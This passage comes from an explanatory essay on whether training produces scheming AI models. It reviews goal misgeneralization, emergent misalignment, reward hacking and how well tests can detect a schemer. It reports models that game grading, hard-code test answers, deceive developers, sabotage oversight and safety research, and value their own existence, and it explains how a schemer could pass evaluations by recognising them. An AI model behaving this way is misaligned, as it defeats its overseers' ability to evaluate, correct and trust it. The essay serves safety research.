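| Greenblatt, 2025 | The first AIs that could replace top human experts | About 25% |
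| *Thinking about reasoning models made me less worried about scheming*, 2025 | The first AIs that could speed up alignment research tenfold, allowing for developers' efforts to prevent scheming | About 15%, down from about 25% |

Carlsmith assumes that the model is goal-directed and understands its situation, and his figure covers any such model that performs well in substantial part to gain power. He says the number is based on intuition. He thinks the risk would be lower if developers used shorter tasks, and higher for more powerful models.

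The odds at 25% are 333 times the odds at 0.1%, a difference of only about 8.4 bits. Nobody can measure volumes or description lengths in a large network precisely enough to resolve a difference that small. Carlsmith wants the theoretical arguments made more precise, but he says in *Empirical work that might shed light on scheming* that he expects to learn the most from experiments.

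## Values observed in trained models

Different accounts of what training selects lead to different predictions about the goals it will produce, so experiments can help decide between them.

A plain count treats every goal that fits the training as equally likely. Nearly all of those goals are odd combinations that nobody would think of, so a plain count predicts that unintended goals will look arbitrary and that retraining from another random start will usually produce a different one. If we weight goals by simplicity instead, the few that the network can represent most briefly should appear repeatedly across training runs. A selection-based account, such as the behavioural selection model, predicts the goals that lead to the best-rewarded behaviour, but when several goals earn the same reward, it gives no basis for predicting which will emerge.

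| | Plain count | Weighted by simplicity | Based on selection |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unintended goals | Look arbitrary | Are simple, given what the network already represents | Lead to whatever behaviour earns reward |
| Repeated training runs | Produce different goals | Usually produce the same goal | Produce equally well-rewarded behaviour, perhaps from different goals |
| A few examples that separate two goals | Hardly help, since countless other goals still fit | Rule out a simple rival | Help if they change which goal earns more |

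### The coin and the corner

*Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) describes the agent mentioned earlier, which learned to run right instead of collecting a coin. The researchers trained it on CoinRun, a video game with enemies and obstacles in which only the coin gave a reward. During training, the coin was always next to the wall at the right-hand end of the level. The game kept generating new levels, so the agent couldn't memorise a route. When the coin was somewhere else, the agent still ran skilfully to the end. The researchers call this goal misgeneralisation, because the agent keeps its abilities in a new situation but uses them to pursue the wrong goal.

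At least three simple goals fit the training levels: get the coin, reach the wall, and go right. To separate the last two, the researchers made the end wall permeable, and the agent ran straight through it all 114 times it got there. But the agent's training also used a critic, which estimates how much reward is on the way, and its estimates were highest just before the wall. Whether a coin was visible made no noticeable difference to them. So two parts of one system, trained on the same levels, had learned different substitutes for the coin, which fits poorly with the view that a system stores a single goal in one place.

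The agents behaved consistently across random seeds (the numbers that fix a training run's random choices), which we wouldn't expect from a plain count. However, the researchers had deliberately designed games with an obvious substitute for the intended goal, so we can't infer from their results how often agents learn such a substitute when nobody has deliberately included one.

Moving the coin in 2% of the training levels made the agents much better at going for it, even though an agent that always ran to the right would have lost at most 2% of the available reward. The actual loss would have been smaller, because the agent would have run into some of the moved coins by accident.

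Hubinger's reading that a model can pick up a rough substitute for the intended goal early in training is compatible with Davis's reading that the mistake was easy to fix. A model may well learn the substitute first when it earns as much reward as the intended goal, but there seem to be few serious substitutes, so ruling one out can be enough. The fix required knowing which substitute to rule out and being able to build levels that ruled it out.

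In another game, an agent learned to find cheese that was always in the top right corner of a maze during training. When the cheese was placed elsewhere, the agent still went to the corner. Langosco and colleagues then varied the cheese's position within a region around the corner. The agent kept using the corner as a guide until the region was quite large, even though going there no longer always worked. From Davis's argument, we would have expected a quicker correction.

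In a third game, the agent learned to reach a yellow line, then had to choose between a yellow gem and a red line. It chose the gem 89% of the time. Counting rules gives no reason to expect this preference, since "go to yellow things" and "go to lines" are one rule each. The result resembles the experiment in which networks with a strong simplicity bias relied on a band of colour and ignored the handwritten digit.

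The way developers combine rewards from different levels also affects which goal an agent learns. Standard training maximises the average reward, so an agent can do badly on rare levels with little effect on its average. Developers can instead minimise the agent's largest regret, where regret is the gap between the reward it gets on a level and the most it could have got. *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (2025) shows that an agent that has learned the wrong goal can still come close to the best possible average, but not to the smallest possible worst-case regret. In experiments with simple grid worlds, training methods based on regret were more robust, though they didn't always produce the ideal behaviour. The same goals are possible under both methods, so counting them can't explain the difference.

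### Emergent misalignment

Language models start with far more knowledge than a game-playing agent, and this seems to affect which unintended behaviour they learn.

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests paired with insecure code. The model then gave harmful answers to questions unrelated to programming, a phenomenon researchers call emergent misalignment. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (Domingues, Akhtar and colleagues, 2026) reports that the model suggested violence as a way to make money quickly and advocated wiping out humanity.

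The training data of bad code didn't determine how the model should answer other questions. The model could have written bad code and otherwise stayed the same, or changed in any number of peculiar ways. A simple counting argument would predict a peculiar change, because there are so many possible ones. Instead, the model's behaviour became broadly malicious.

Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, reproduced the effect at OpenAI by training models on bad advice in eight areas, including health, law and car maintenance, with three seeds of each model. Every set of bad advice caused broad misalignment, while good advice in the same areas didn't.

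Wang and colleagues also tried reinforcement learning, which gives a model only a score for each answer instead of a written example to imitate. Rewarding bad answers still made models misaligned in many areas. The researchers take this as a sign that general misalignment is "easy to specify", perhaps because the model already represents it.

To find that representation, they used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a network's internal activity into features that people can try to interpret. They searched 2.1 million features for ones that became more active after fine-tuning on bad advice. The feature that most strongly controlled misalignment responded most to quotations from morally questionable characters. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it suppressed misalignment in the fine-tuned models.

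Wang and colleagues suggest the following explanation:

1. During pretraining, the model learns to imitate many kinds of character, including bad ones.
2. Fine-tuning rewards it for giving bad advice about, say, cars.
3. Strengthening a character who gives bad advice makes those answers more likely, which lowers the loss.
4. The same character also behaves badly in other situations, so the model does too.

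Vetter, Kaczér and colleagues found similar features in four open models (*Data Attribution of Emergent Misalignment with Persona Features*, 2026). Strengthening a single feature could make up to 62% of an aligned model's answers misaligned. When they searched a million web documents for text related to these features, they repeatedly found stories about villains and domination.

These results fit the simplicity-weighted account well, because a network that has already learned a great deal about villains can specify one in few bits. But the fit is partly hindsight, since nobody measured how many bits "act like a villain" takes up in GPT-4o and then predicted the result.

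There is some evidence that a model's alignment after fine-tuning can be partly predicted in advance. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) recorded models' internal activity on a set of questions before any narrow fine-tuning. From these recordings they could predict between 20% and 50% of the variation in how well aligned the models' answers to those questions would be afterwards. This is not enough to forecast a model's values, but unlike a count of imaginable goals, it is based on measurements of a network.

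### How much the effect varies

Domingues and colleagues fine-tuned eight open models on 13 datasets each and measured eight kinds of misbehaviour, such as deception and discrimination. They scored each change in misbehaviour as a share of the largest possible increase. For example, if a model misbehaved 20% of the time before fine-tuning and 60% afterwards, the score would be 0.5, because the rate rose by 40 percentage points out of a possible 80.

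The average score ranged from 0.001 for Qwen3.8-27B to 0.565 for Ministral-3-14B and had no clear relationship to model size. Qwen's score may be so low because the fine-tuning method leaves much of its unusual architecture untouched. Deception increased in every model.

Misaligned models differed in how they misbehaved. Domingues and colleagues compared 1,317 pairs of fine-tuned models that gave misaligned answers to the standard test questions at exactly the same rate. In 68% of these pairs, the scores for at least one kind of misbehaviour differed by more than 0.2. Wang and colleagues saw similar differences between versions of GPT-4o. The version trained on insecure code more often mentioned a desire for control, while those trained on bad advice more often gave users harmful advice.

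The trained models show more variety than a single villainous character would explain, but much less than a plain count predicts. Some of this variety might be chance, because Domingues and colleagues trained each combination of model and dataset only once.

Rao, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *An Emergent Mirage*, question how robust the phenomenon is. Wang and colleagues had found that about 120 examples of secure code were enough to realign a misaligned GPT-4o. Rao and colleagues trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on bad financial advice, then good, then bad again. At first, 40 examples of good advice seemed to realign the model, and the second round of bad advice hardly affected it. But the good answers were much longer than the bad ones. When the researchers made the lengths similar, they could misalign the model again.

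This finding means that a detail as incidental as answer length can affect how a model generalises, which is a problem for forecasts based on counting goals or on how simple those goals are. It doesn't overturn the result for GPT-4o, which came from different data.

### Narrow and general solutions

A model that has learned to give bad medical advice could in principle behave well on every other subject. Anna Soligo, Edward Turner and colleagues produced such a model by adding a penalty for changing its behaviour elsewhere. They compared this narrow solution with the general one that ordinary fine-tuning produces.

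The general solution was more efficient, meaning that it reached a lower loss for a given amount of change to the parameters. It was also more stable, because disturbing the parameters harmed its performance less. Zhang and colleagues describe the general solution as much easier to achieve.

This is about as close as anyone has come to measuring the odds formula's inputs for two kinds of values. If a solution survives larger disturbances, more of the nearby parameter settings implement it, so stability gives a rough idea of its volume. Efficiency is more relevant to selection, because fine-tuning starts from an existing model and a short run can't change it much. Here stability and efficiency both favour the general solution, and ordinary training finds it. But stability under some disturbances doesn't measure total volume, so we can't determine exactly how much volume and selection each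 contribute to the odds.

Training favours the general solution even though it seems to change behaviour much more. A person might describe the general solution as "be bad", which is shorter than "give bad medical advice" for the narrow one. But the general solution ruins nearly everything the developer wanted, which the narrow one would preserve. A small change to a network's parameters can greatly change its values.

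Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to reach a less harmful solution without adding a penalty. They fine-tuned Qwen2.5-32B on risky financial advice using five learning-rate schedules. A schedule that led to a better solution should have produced a run that fitted the data at least as well as another run but behaved much better on other questions. They found small differences of this kind, which shrank as they evaluated more of the models' answers. In most of their experiments, lower training loss went with more misalignment.

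That is evidence against the idea that the model reached the general solution only because training took one particular path through parameter space. But the test varied only the step size, on a single model and dataset, so other changes to training might still make a difference.

### What models learn from cheating

Selection-based accounts work best when developers reward something they didn't mean to. Redwood Research reports that current AI systems routinely write the expected answers to tests directly into their code, train on test data and play down problems with their work. This behaviour, known as reward hacking, can raise a system's score, so training unsurprisingly produces it. It is much less obvious what a system that learns to cheat will do in other situations.

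Wang and colleagues trained models to cheat on real coding problems. These models scored 0% on the main test for misalignment, but they became more deceptive and more likely to sabotage oversight.

In 2025, researchers at Anthropic gave a model documents about reward hacking and then trained it on some of the company's real coding tasks, which it could pass by cheating. As the model learned to cheat, it also became more willing to deceive its developers, cooperate with malicious users and sabotage AI safety research.

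Then they changed the model's training instructions to say that cheating was acceptable in that setting. The model still cheated almost every time it could, but the wider misalignment fell by 75% to 90%. Researchers call this technique inoculation prompting.

This result is hard to explain by goals and rewards alone, because the model could have acquired the same goals in both versions of the experiment, and training rewarded the same cheating. Plausibly, cheating is typical of an untrustworthy character only when it goes against instructions. If so, a few words can greatly change the odds of two solutions that earn the same reward. In Redwood Research's model, that change would have to come from implicit priors, the part that behaviour doesn't determine.

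The result is also a reason not to treat a selection ratio as a fixed property of gradient descent, because an estimate from the first version of the experiment would have been badly wrong for the second.

### Agreement between models

If training picked goals more or less at random, separately trained models should have few goals in common. The evidence is indirect, because researchers mostly measure biases and stated preferences, not goals.

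The closest comparisons use the same model and data with different seeds. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* (2025) examines cognitive biases across three seeds. Some biases hardly changed, while others were close to zero with one seed and much stronger with another. Averaging over the seeds showed a common pattern, which closely matched that of a fully fine-tuned model.

*Off-Target Effects of Response-Style Alignment in a Korean 27B Language Model* (2026) reports a similar result for a side effect of training a model to respond in a certain style. The share of stereotyped answers rose with all three seeds, by 1.24, 0.57 and 0.66 percentage points. But if increases and decreases were equally likely, all three changes would go in the same direction a quarter of the time, and only the largest increase was clearly above zero.

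Models from different developers also agree quite often. In *Deep Value Benchmark* (2025), which tests whether models generalise from deep values or shallow preferences, two models gave the same answer 74% of the time on average. The figure was 76.8% for models from the same developer and 72.2% for models from different ones, so agreement on this test depended fairly little on whether two models shared a developer.

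Differences between models are easier to see when a request forces them to choose between two reasonable values. Zhang, Sleight and colleagues (2025) generated over 300,000 such requests for *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models*. One was for a punchy statement, with no caveats, that moving to the cloud is guaranteed to halve a company's computing costs. They gave the requests to 12 leading models from four developers and found wide disagreement across most of the models on more than 70,000 of the requests.

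For most values, the models differed clearly by developer. Anthropic's Claude models prioritised ethical responsibility, Google's Gemini prioritised emotional depth, and OpenAI's models and xAI's Grok favoured efficiency. This pattern looks more like the result of different training choices than of random draws from a huge space of possible values. The requests were chosen to be difficult, so the amount of disagreement is weak evidence of how much the models differ in everyday use.

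In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between pairs of outcomes from a list of 500, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They measured how often a model's preferences formed a cycle, in which it preferred A to B, B to C and C to A. Random choices would produce a cycle in a quarter of all sets of three outcomes. The largest models produced one in less than 1%.

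More capable models also had more similar preferences. *Value Portrait* (2025) provides similar evidence. Across several model families, versions trained to reason scored higher on universalism (concern for everyone's welfare) and benevolence than the models they were based on.

Models might be converging in more than their values. *Language Models Agree With Each Other, Not With Readers* (Nakayashiki and Watanabe, 2026) compared which sentences models and human readers picked out of a text. The agreement score was 0.040 for two readers, 0.056 for two models from 2024, and 0.178 for two models from 2026. This suggests that newer models are becoming more alike in general, although the study only measured agreement about sentences.

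A plain count predicts nearly all of these findings poorly. But the agreement among models is not evidence that training finds the intended values. Mazeika and colleagues found some preferences that no developer would have asked for, such as models valuing their own existence above human wellbeing. The models are also not independent samples. Companies train them on much of the same human writing and use similar methods, so the models could share unintended values as easily as intended ones.

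### Good behaviour as evidence

Developers also test their own models for dangerous behaviour before release. In October 2026, Google reported that Gemini 4 Argon didn't sabotage safety monitoring in tests designed to tempt it to, although in rare cases during training it tried to game its grading. A selection-based account would predict the attempts to game grading. The absence of sabotage is good news, but less so if a schemer would also have avoided sabotage in these tests.

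Suppose we think there's a 25% chance that a model is a schemer, and it passes 20 tests that an honest model would always pass. If a schemer would recognise every test and behave well, the chance stays at 25%. If it would fail to recognise one test in ten and give itself away each time, passing all 20 lowers the chance to about 4%. The 4% figure assumes the tests are independent. If they're all variations on one design, a schemer that recognises one may recognise them all, in which case the chance only falls to about 23%.

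The same problem affects surveys of models' values. A scheming model would choose the benevolent answers for its own reasons, and its preferences could look perfectly consistent. Agreement between models doesn't help, because schemers with very different goals would all have reason to give the answers their developers like.

Tests are more informative about other unintended motivations. Redwood Research argues that a model that cares only about its reward for the current task will probably reveal this in tests at first, since it gains nothing by waiting. If developers then train against the signs they noticed, they may get a model that is harder to catch instead of one with better motives.

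Looking inside a model can reveal changes that its answers don't. Wang and colleagues mixed small amounts of bad data into good data. Once 5% of the data was bad, the feature for morally questionable characters became more active, although the model still scored 0% for misalignment. The feature was also more active in a model that had learned to cheat on coding problems, and that model also scored 0%.

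However, they had found this feature by comparing ordinary models with openly misaligned ones. They point out that their task was relatively easy, because they already knew what the misbehaviour was and could reliably produce it. Researchers would have no such examples to compare from a schemer that has never misbehaved, and nobody knows whether its internal activity would resemble a villain's.
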